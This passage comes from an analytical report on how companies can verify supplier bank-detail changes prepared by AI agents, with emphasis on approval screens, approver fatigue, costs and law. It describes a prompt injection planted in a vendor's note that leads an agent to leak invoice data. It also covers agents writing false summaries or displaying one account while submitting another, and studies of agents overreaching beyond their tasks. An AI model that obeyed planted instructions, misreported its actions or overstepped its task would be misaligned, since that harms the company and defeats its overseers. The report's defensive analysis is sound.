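*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21 per cent of participants failed to notice when half the digits were different. When only one of the eight digits was different, the attack succeeded in 61 per cent of the transactions. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* describes the larger alteration as five or more digits rather than half.

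The 61 per cent figure probably overstates the danger of a swapped account number, since a criminal would struggle to obtain an account one digit away from the genuine one. The 21 per cent who confirmed a payment to a visibly different account are a more realistic guide. The money wasn't real, which may have made participants less careful. But administrators approving a bank-detail change have a harder task, because they didn't choose the new account and can't recognise a wrong one. Many account numbers are also longer now, such as German IBANs, which have 22 characters.

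Software is better than people at comparing numbers. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that customers photograph the transaction on their computer screen with a phone, which would convert the picture to text and compare it with the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people and an iPhone 3GS, the conversion worked in 49 of 60 attempts. Phone cameras have improved since then, but a company can compare two numbers in its own systems without a camera.

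The approval needs a second number that didn't come from the agent. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and Eekelen, 2016) applies a scheme called "What You Enter Is What You Sign", in which customers enter the transaction data themselves instead of only confirming what a screen displays.

A company can do the same during the call-back. The employee leaves the proposed account number hidden, asks the supplier to read out its new number, and types it into an empty field. The record system then compares the typed number with the proposed one. This catches both a substituted account and a digit the agent misread, without relying on anyone to spot the difference. If the employee mistypes a digit, the numbers won't match and the supplier can repeat the number. The comparison doesn't protect the company if the employee copies the number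 from the letter or has called the criminal by mistake.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of the approval screen matters. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a person who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

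The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, making 960 decisions in all. Half the requests were legitimate and half were unsafe, meaning they would break a restriction the user had set. The scenarios covered email and calendars, shared documents and procurement, and some took the agent 12 steps.

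The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another displayed its exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, arranged the same facts as the log around a statement of the consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether this broke the rule.

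| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most relevant finding for tying approval to the exact change is that volunteers who saw the exact arguments of the agent's next action still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the problem was visible only in connection with the agent's earlier steps, as is true of a false bank-detail change.

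The last two screens did not differ reliably. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, volunteers with either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The study supports supplying the evidence more strongly than it supports any particular way of arranging it.

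The researchers did not preregister their analysis, meaning they did not publicly commit to a method before seeing the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. Volunteers with no money at stake may also behave differently from finance staff. Probably the biggest difference from real work is that half the requests were unsafe, whereas an administrator may see only a few false changes a year.

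If 20 of every 1,000 bank-detail changes were false and the study's rates applied, switching from the short description to the consequence statement would reduce the false changes approved from 11 to about 5 and raise the genuine changes refused from about 82 to 139. Real administrators would probably refuse fewer of both, but a company still has to count wrongly refused suppliers as well as frauds prevented.

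### What the approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for approval screens: restate what the user allowed, show the exact action, state its combined consequence, and link each claim to evidence the reviewer can open. For a bank-detail change, these principles suggest the contents in the table below. The right-hand column matters as much as the left because a deceived agent can write a false summary.

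| What the administrator sees | Where it must come from |
|---|---|
| The company's rule, for example "no new account without a call-back" | The company's stored policy |
| The supplier's name and record number, and the old and new accounts in full | The record system's fixed copy of the request |
| The effective date and the next payments affected | The record system, using unpaid invoices |
| The original letter or email, with the full sender address | The mail system or document archive |
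| Who called the supplier, on what number, and whether the account numbers matched | The employee who called and the record system |
| The account-name result | The bank |
| Recent changes to the supplier's contact details, and who confirmed them | The change log |

Some systems display only the last four digits of an account number. That is not enough here, because another account with the same last four digits would look identical.

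The approver should see the source document as the company received it, since an agent's extract may leave out the sentence or sender address that exposes the fraud. Showing the text extracted for the agent beside an image of the page also helps. If the text includes an instruction that isn't visible on the page, somebody has hidden it in the document.

For the $48,000 supplier, the record system might generate this consequence statement: "From 1 June, all payments to this supplier will go to the account ending in 4471. The next payment is $48,000 on 30 June." Ordinary software can fill in these sentences from stored fields, without a language model. The company can show the agent's own explanation lower down, labelled as unverified, or leave it out.

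The statement should also mention earlier events that weaken the evidence. In the example of the March and May letters, each step followed the rules, and the fraud is visible only when the steps are viewed together. A screen limited to the May request would show a completed call-back and look reassuring. A better screen would add, "The call-back used a number that changed in March because of an emailed letter. Nobody confirmed that change."

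Missing evidence has to be visible as well, so "No call-back recorded" is better than an empty space, which an administrator may overlook. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement could mislead reviewers, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one. Links to the letter, the call-back note and the change log let the administrator check what the statement says.

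All this depends on the screen being genuine. Alzomai and colleagues point out that malicious software on a computer can alter both what the user sees and what the computer sends. An agent that operates the administrator's browser or writes the approval request in a chat window could similarly display 4471 and submit 9026. Binding exposes this only if the fingerprint covers what she saw, so the approval page should come directly from the record system, on a device or in a session the agent can't control.

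Some decisions don't need a person. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their screen as an automatic barrier that blocked any action it judged a violation or lacked the evidence to judge. With two small open-weights models, the barrier reduced the number of attack runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The rules for a bank-detail change are simpler than most of the rules the monitor had to apply. If there is no call-back note, or the number the supplier read out doesn't match, the record system can disable the "approve" button.

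## Why approvers let bad changes through

An approver can let a bad change through even when her screen is complete and accurate. She may have stopped reading because she has seen too many requests, she may trust the agent that prepared the change, or she may have seen so few frauds that she no longer expects one. In other cases, the screen omits the facts that would expose the fraud. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. A shorter queue, for example, helps a tired approver but not one whose screen omits the call-back.

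### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as people face repeated approval requests. Researchers have to compare responses to similar requests early and late in a series to detect it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask users by default before it ran commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

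Fatigue would produce such a fall, but a difference between testers might too. The article doesn't state whether Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. Even among testers who saw the command early, about 83 per cent approved it, so something other than fatigue must explain most of those approvals. The testers were working in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing human review with a product that replaces it.

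Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another blamed deadlines, which finance departments also face before each payment run. These accounts are self-reported and probably understate the carelessness.

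### Trust in the agent

Automation bias can lead a person to accept even the first recommendation of the day simply because a machine made it. Skitka's students, for example, followed a flight aid that their other instruments contradicted. Fatigue grows with the number of requests, but people also tend to trust a machine more as it builds a record of being right. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

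When an agent has entered 100 bank-detail changes correctly, that record mostly shows that it copies account numbers accurately. The administrator has good reason to trust that accuracy, but the agent will copy a criminal's number from a fraudulent letter just as accurately.

Supervising an agent also takes effort. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people overseeing agents that operated web pages with deceptive designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. Supervision helped avoid more of the traps, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load rose. This suggests that somebody following an agent's steps may overlook the rest of the page, though the experiment did not isolate automation bias.

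### Missing information

An alert, sceptical approver can still approve a false change if nothing on her screen looks wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that prompts that read only "Allow this action?" leave users to guess whether the action is safe. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers who saw more of the evidence gave fewer unsafe approvals, a difference that fatigue alone can't explain.

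*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Gaps in user review were a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. Six reports involved both. In one case, the prompt requested permission to run a file called setup.py. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the file contained.

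Most of the failures that Zhong and colleagues attribute to user review involved no review. They link this to the number of prompts, which reaches hundreds in some sessions, so fatigue may lead people to switch the safeguard off. Because people publish reports when something goes wrong, the 290 cases can't show how often approval fails.

### One false change among 400

Suppose a company processes 1,200 bank-detail changes a year and three are fraudulent. An approver who reviews them all handles about five per working day and receives a fraudulent one every four months on average. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.75 per cent of the time.

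Warning signs are hard to use when innocent oddities greatly outnumber frauds. Suppose, using invented percentages, that slight oddities such as a new sender or a bank in another region appear in 60 per cent of false changes and 5 per cent of genuine ones. In a year, an approver might see about two odd-looking frauds and 60 odd-looking genuine requests. If she investigated them all, she would find an innocent explanation about 97 per cent of the time. After hearing dozens of innocent explanations, she will be inclined to assume another. A company should therefore make the call-back for every change, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

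People tend to overlook rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If those rates applied to the three frauds a year, the company would miss about one every five years at the lower rate and nearly one a year at the higher.

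*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, attributes the effect mainly to a change in how people decide. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from other objects, but they need more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, so experience does little to prevent it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses mainly to attention drifting from the search, based on an experiment with 60 people.

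These findings make it plausible that approvers miss more frauds when frauds are rare, but the laboratory miss rates don't apply directly to bank-detail approvals. A false bank-detail change may contain no visible flaw, unlike an X-ray with a weapon in it. An administrator can also take several minutes and ask a colleague, while participants in search experiments often answer within seconds. Targets in the meta-analysis appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of trials, which is more often than one in 400.

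The effect also depends on feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, people comparing unfamiliar faces showed it only when the experimenters told them whether each answer was right. The same was true in tests with road hazards and blood cells. In some classification tasks without feedback, people showed the opposite effect and began to count doubtful cases as targets.

An approver who refuses a genuine supplier's change hears a complaint within days, but if she approves a fraudulent one, she may not find out for a month or two. Hearing about wrong refusals sooner probably pushes her towards approval, though this is conjecture, since the experiments gave feedback on both kinds of error or on neither.

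### Yan's study of permission rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval in conditions that should have made it fairly easy. Requests were few, unwanted actions were common, and each prompt explained in plain language what data, recipient or amount was involved. The analysis covered 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day that included emails and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

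Participants in one group decided on every action. In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Average prompts |
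|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 10.0 |
| Standing rules, then the participant if the rule was "ask" | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% (133 of 199) | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-first design, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but an analysis of only the original random sample gave a similar gap of 25 points between the rules and approval of every action.

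The rules did so little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the agent would request, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. But some said before the task that they would never want a particular action, then approved it when prompted.

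The comparison of approval rates, 66.8 per cent against 40.3 per cent, was exploratory. Participants with rules saw an overreaching action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, so the 66.8 per cent excludes everyone whose rules had already blocked the action. Yan therefore can't establish that writing rules made people more permissive. The figures for blocked actions don't have this problem because they cover every participant and every overreaching action.

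The 40.3 per cent is also a poor estimate of how often people would approve a fraud. An action could go beyond the task and still be welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided every time approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action lowers the rate to 32.4 per cent. Nobody's real money was at stake, and we can learn little about fatigue from 18 actions in about 11 minutes.

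The study shows that people approve useful-looking proposals that nobody requested. An administrator could do the same if an agent that was only supposed to record an invoice offered to "update" the supplier's bank details. The approval screen should therefore state who requested the change, and if nobody did, that should be reason enough to refuse it. Companies should also be wary of choosing the "ask" setting as a compromise between "allow" and "never", because it protects them only if the approver later refuses the bad changes.

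### Approval rates in programming tools

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Even a perfect approver would approve 99.75 per cent of the 1,200 bank-detail changes. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer was known.

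Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may scrutinise a whole plan more closely than a single command, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have switched off individual prompts at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

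A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of programming prompts a day, often about commands that are harmless or easy to reverse. The approver in the example sees five bank-detail changes a day, any of which could divert $48,000 a month. She has more time for each and more reason to use it, so the rates from programming tools probably overstate how careless she would be. But she may also approve invoices, expenses and new users from the same list, so a company assessing fatigue should count everything she approves.

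### Asking less often

If fatigue is the cause, fewer requests should help, and the decline among Anthropic's testers is the best evidence for this. But in Yan's study, participants who received about 10 prompts were no better at blocking overreach than those who received 18, although the day may have been too short to tire anyone.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside so that the user can review them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer interactions with the user, and agents succeeded as often as before. However, these tasks did not test whether people reviewing a batch of changes would notice a harmful one.

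A company could remove low-risk approvals, such as corrections to the format of a supplier's postal address, from the administrator's list and keep bank-detail changes on it. It shouldn't let software learn from her past decisions which changes to approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference. Software trained on 1,197 genuine changes and three frauds would also learn mainly to approve.

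Automatic checks make fraud rarer among the requests an approver sees, so she has even less reason to expect it. If three of 1,200 requests are fraudulent and the checks stop two of them, the share of false requests reaching her falls from one in 400 to one in 1,198. The company is much safer overall, but it shouldn't design the checks on the assumption that she will catch what they miss.

Anthropic responded by having a model review most actions in place of the user. The model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the model as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Such a model would be less useful for vendor records, because a criminal's account number looks like any other.

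### Refusing some changes outright

A rule that refuses a change works no matter how tired or trusting the approver is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, but they also stopped 11 necessary actions because they covered broad categories.

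A company can write narrower rules, such as refusing every bank-detail change that an agent proposes while processing an invoice, since it can require suppliers to announce new accounts separately. It could go further and accept bank-detail changes only from an employee who has completed the call-back, but the agent would then lose a task it usually does well. Refusal is therefore best for routes that genuine suppliers don't need. A cap on repeated requests, like the one Aljumaily and colleagues simulated, also works without the approver's attention, but only after the first request.

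### Escalating after the agent reads outside material

Another proposal is to require closer review when the agent has read something from outside the company. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* discusses the broader idea of adapting screening to the risk of each action. Of the approaches it surveys, this is the only one said to combine low fatigue with high security, and no commercial product had adopted it at the time. Claude Code scans incoming material for planted instructions, but according to Anthropic, the warning goes to the agent, not to a person.

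If a warning appeared whenever the agent had read material from outside the company, it would appear for almost every bank-detail change in accounts payable, because the supplier's letter is outside material. Approvers would soon stop noticing it. A more selective warning would appear when the edit doesn't match the task, for instance when the agent was asked to record an invoice but changed an account.

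None of these works tests either trigger on finance staff. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who still approved 46.1 per cent of them. Escalation should therefore add new evidence, such as a second call-back by a different employee.

### Rotating approvers

None of the studies described here tested rotating approvers. Rotation might reduce fatigue that builds up during a long session, but it doesn't make frauds more common among the changes each approver sees. If three approvers shared the 1,200 changes equally, each would see an average of one fraud a year.

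Evidence is inconclusive on whether having two people examine each request helps them catch rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the effect and another in which it did not. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals.

### Planting test cases

Planted test cases have the most experimental support of the remedies for the rarity of bad changes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms.

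Becker and colleagues tried spreading the test cases out. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Ten per cent of 250 ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Inserting the extra trials as a single block worked about as well.

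In later experiments, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. The researchers conclude that test cases help by making a target seem more common, and only if they closely resemble real targets. Airports already use a similar method. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a traveller's bag, then tells the officer who spots it that it was a test.

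For vendor records, a test case would be a false bank-detail change that the company puts in the queue. It should copy real frauds, for example with a convincing letter and a call-back to a recently changed number. An obvious forgery would only train approvers to notice obvious forgeries. The record system must cancel the change automatically if somebody approves it, so no payment can go to the invented account. An employee should also make sure that nobody contacts the real supplier about it.

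Two tests a month would raise the share of false requests from 0.25 to about 2.2 per cent, which may be too few to change what an approver expects. Matching the 10 per cent in the students' ordinary trials, before the researchers added any test cases, would take about 130 tests a year. That many would take up time and might make approvers refuse more genuine suppliers. None of these studies tested finance staff.

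Even so, the tests would be a useful way to measure how often approvers miss fraud. A company with three frauds a year can't learn this rate from experience, particularly if some go unnoticed. If approvers let through six of 24 test cases, the estimated miss rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 47 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but the company could conclude from it that it can't rely on approval alone. The missed cases would also show which facts approvers overlooked, and the record system may be able to check some of those automatically.

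## What the checks cost and when they are worth it

If approval alone misses too many frauds, a company needs other checks, and their main cost is staff time. Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how often bank-detail changes are fraudulent, how much money a fraud would take, and how many frauds the check would stop.

### Five kinds of cost

Staff time is the easiest cost to count. If a call-back takes an employee 20 minutes, including finding the number, retrying unanswered calls, and recording the result, then 1,200 changes a year take 400 hours, or a little over a fifth of a full-time job. At an assumed $60 an hour for pay and overheads, each call-back costs $20 and the year's total is $24,000.

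A better approval screen adds far less time. Based on the decision times Hossain and colleagues measured, replacing a short description with a consequence statement would add about 17 seconds per change, or about 6 hours a year.

Sorting out wrongly refused changes could take more time than the reading. At the refusal rates in the same study, administrators would turn away about 71 more genuine changes a year. If each one takes half an hour to sort out, that adds 35 hours. Call-backs also delay genuine changes. If staff can't reach 5 per cent of genuine suppliers, 60 changes a year stay on hold until somebody finds another way to confirm them.

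Delays mainly hurt the supplier. A week's delay in a $48,000 payment costs a supplier that borrows at 8 per cent a year about $74. If the supplier can't borrow, it may have trouble paying its own staff.

The checks also take time, but they add to a company's total workload only if it skipped call-backs before it used an AI agent. Suppose the agent saves ten minutes of reading and typing per change, or 200 hours a year, and call-backs take 400 hours. Changes made by clerks needed call-backs too, so a company that already made them still saves 200 hours. If it used to skip them, handling the changes safely will take 200 hours a year more than before.

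Pressure to make exceptions is harder to put a monetary figure on, because it makes the check less effective rather than more expensive. Suppose a call-back stops nine in ten frauds, but staff skip it for the 10 per cent of requests that claim to be urgent. The check would still stop 81 per cent of frauds if criminals claimed urgency only as often as real suppliers do, but 45 per cent if half of fraudulent requests did.

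### The break-even rule

A check pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*,

where

- *p* is the probability that a bank-detail change is fraudulent;
- *L* is what the company would lose for good if the fraud succeeded, after any recovery;
- *s* is the share of frauds that this check stops and the company's other controls would have missed;
- *c* is the full cost of the check per change.

With three frauds among 1,200 changes, *p* is 0.25 per cent. If each fraud exposes $96,000, or two monthly payments, the average change has an expected loss of $240. A call-back that stops 90 per cent of frauds therefore saves an average of $216 per change and costs $20. It would break even if it stopped only one fraud in 12.

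The table shows the average loss a check prevents per change, still assuming 1,200 changes a year and $96,000 per fraud. A $20 call-back is worth making wherever that loss is above $20.

| Fraud rate | Check stops 90% | Check stops 50% | Check stops 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a year | $216 | $120 | $24 |
| One a year | $72 | $40 | $8 |
| One every three years | $24 | $13 | $3 |
| One every ten years | $7 | $4 | $1 |

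At 90 per cent, the break-even point is one fraud in 4,320 changes, or about one every three and a half years. Errors in the cost estimate matter much less. Adding half an hour of work for each of the 60 suppliers that staff can't reach raises the cost per change from $20 to only $21.50.

The fraud rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. The Port of Seattle suffered two frauds in a period with 263 bank-detail changes, about one in 130, but its auditors counted the changes because of the frauds, so the typical rate is probably lower. The loss may also be smaller than $96,000. If the company usually recovered half its money, the call-back would save $108 per change, still five times its cost.

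Because the rule compares averages, it can mislead a small company. A company that expects a fraud every four years has a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in a given year, and its managers may decide that the calls achieve nothing. If losing $96,000 would put the company out of business, it should make the calls even below the break-even point, for the same reason people insure their houses.

### Four policies on the same numbers

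The next table compares four policies for the same 1,200 changes and three frauds. The minutes and the shares of fraud stopped are assumptions. The email figure is based on the attacker being able to read the confirming mailbox, or having already altered the contact details, in four frauds out of ten. The approval figures come from the earlier illustration, in which one approver lets through 72 per cent of false requests and a call-back stops nine in ten of those.

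| Policy | Minutes per change | Staff cost a year | Frauds stopped | Expected fraud loss a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | $0 | 0% | $288,000 | $288,000 |
| Email to the contact on file | 3 | $3,600 | 60% | $115,200 | $118,800 |
| Administrator approval alone | 5 | $6,000 | 28% | $207,400 | $213,400 |
| Call-back plus approval | 25 | $30,000 | 93% | $20,700 | $50,700 |

Approval alone costs more than emailing the supplier and works less well, because the administrator has no independent evidence of who owns the account. A company that has only an approval step would gain more from adding an automatic email to the supplier than from adding a second approver.

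Call-back plus approval costs $26,400 a year more than email confirmation and prevents another $94,500 in losses. This advantage depends on how often criminals control the supplier's mailbox. If email stops 60 per cent of frauds, call-back plus approval is cheaper overall when the company faces at least 0.84 frauds a year, or one every 14 months. If email stops 80 per cent, the company must face more than two a year, and at 90 per cent nearly ten. Nobody publishes the share of frauds that email stops, so a company can't calculate with confidence that it should telephone every supplier, though it can be much more confident about telephoning those it pays the most.

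### Choosing which changes to check by phone

By the same rule, at the assumed fraud rate, a $20 call-back that stops 90 per cent of frauds is worth its cost only when more than about $8,900 is at stake. That is the exposure for a supplier receiving roughly $4,400 a month. This minimum assumes that the call-back is the only check, and it is higher if an automatic email already stops some of the frauds.

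The amount at stake can be much larger than the next invoice. An attacker could change the bank details for the $48,000 supplier in a week when its only unpaid invoice is for $300, then wait for a larger one.

A call is also more worthwhile when a change is more likely to be fraudulent. If one in 20 bank detail changes that follow a recent edit to the supplier's contact details is fraudulent, calling the number on file before that edit is worth its cost when more than $444 is at risk.

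A fixed threshold creates a new risk, because fraud below it rises once criminals learn of the exemption. Suppose 700 of the 1,200 changes concern suppliers with less than $8,900 at stake, and $3,000 on average. At the usual fraud rate, exempting them saves $14,000 in calls and costs about $4,700 in extra fraud. But if criminals learn of the exemption and submit ten false changes a year, each for a supplier with about $8,500 at stake, the exemption costs $76,500. An insider can reveal the threshold, and an outsider can find it by noticing which requests lead to a phone call.

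Random calls make this harder. If staff call one in four of the exempt suppliers, they spend $3,500 a year and have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten false changes. Once they catch one, they can go back to calling every supplier until the attempts stop. The company should also add up the exposure from all changes made in the same few days, because an agent that reads one manipulated spreadsheet could redirect payments for 20 suppliers at $4,000 each, with every change below the threshold.

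### What finance departments report

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a professional body for corporate treasury staff, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026. Truist, an American bank that sells fraud protection, funded the survey. Seventy-six per cent said their organisations had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. This category includes forged cheques as well as payment diversion. Among the organisations that experienced fraud, 30 per cent recovered more than three quarters of the money they lost and 20 per cent recovered nothing. Twenty-four per cent of those with revenue below $1 billion recovered nothing, compared with 19 per cent of larger ones, so a small company should assume a higher *L* for the same payment.

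Call-backs are already standard policy among these organisations. According to AFP, 94 per cent verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records, and 63 per cent of respondents rated this very effective. The same proportion require senior managers to sign off transactions above a certain size, but only 52 per cent rated that very effective. These ratings are opinions, so they can't be used to set a value for *s*, but they match the order in the table of four policies.

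Staff don't always follow the policy. One respondent described a fraudster who posed as a client and emailed new bank details. The accounts payable team called the number in his email, and he confirmed the details. The payment still went to the old account because the company's system had failed to save the new one. When the fraudster complained, the company wired him the money, but the wire came back because his account couldn't accept wires. At another organisation, somebody entered a false account before the treasury department could confirm it. A hold would have prevented this.

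PYMNTS Intelligence's *68% of Finance Leaders Say AI Gives Fraudsters the Upper Hand* presents a November study of 150 American treasury and finance executives. Only 12 per cent, or about 18 people, strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. That figure excludes executives who merely agreed. PYMNTS produced the study with Bottomline, which sells software for business payments and fraud prevention and so benefits if executives think that manual checks are failing.

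The same study found that 65 per cent of teams with mostly or somewhat automated verification stopped at least 90 per cent of fraud attempts before a loss. Automation may not be the reason, since companies that can afford it may also have more staff and better banks. Companies also can't count attempts they never noticed. Surveys in this field disagree even on basic facts, such as how many organisations use AI against fraud. AFP found that 17 per cent use it against payments fraud, whereas PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Fights Back* found that 57 per cent use no AI tools to detect fraud in supplier payments, which leaves 43 per cent that do.

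These answers don't show how many minutes a call-back takes or how many days a supplier waits, so a company should time a few dozen of its own calls and use the result in place of the 20 minutes assumed here. AFP also advises companies to set standard turnaround times for payments and to examine emergency payments closely. Staff can then cite a rule when a caller demands an exception.

### Who bears the loss under American payment law

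In the United States, a company that sends money to an unchecked account number will usually bear any loss. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, lets the bank that receives the money rely on the account number alone, even if the name on the payment order belongs to someone else, unless the bank actually knows of the mismatch. The bank has no duty to look for one.

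In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied this section to a bank-detail change. Studco, a metal fabricator, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for over nine years. In October 2018 it received an email, supposedly from Olympic, with details of a new account at a credit union in Virginia. The email came from an "Olysteel.net" address instead of Olympic's real domain, "Olysteel.com". Studco didn't verify the change and sent four payments totalling $558,868.71. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, whom the fraudsters had duped with a fake job. Nobody recovered any of the money, and Studco paid Olympic's four invoices again.

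The credit union's software had recorded that the name on each payment didn't match the account holder's. It produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, many for trivial differences such as a missing initial, and nobody routinely read them. A trial judge decided that a bank with reasonable routines would have noticed the mismatch, and ordered the credit union to repay Studco. The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in March 2025 because an unread warning is not actual knowledge. Under the code, a payer that an impostor has fooled into giving its bank a false account number must absorb the loss itself.

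One of the three judges, Wynn, thought the credit union might have learned of the mismatch before the last two payments, because its compliance manager had started investigating Taylor's account after she tried to wire money overseas. He still ruled against Studco because, in his view, a payer can seek a refund only from its own bank, which must then recover the money from the next bank in the chain.

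On the assumptions used here, a call-back would have cost Studco about $20. If a call stops nine frauds in ten and as much money is at stake as in Studco's case, the check pays for itself even if only one change in 25,000 is fraudulent. The case also shows why American companies can't rely on the receiving bank to check the account name.

### What insurers require

Insurance may return some of the money, but ordinary crime policies often don't cover payment diversion. Ward and Smith's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy*, an article by a law firm that represents policyholders, says employee theft cover doesn't apply because the employee was a victim. Many courts have also rejected computer fraud claims, reasoning that a person decided to make the transfer and the computer only carried the email. Edwards, Kenny & Bray's *Insureds, Beware! When Fraud Coverage Won’t Cover You* describes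 a company that called the number on the fraudsters' letterhead, changed the account and paid them about $7 million. An American appeals court upheld the insurer's refusal to pay because it considered the email only incidental to the loss.

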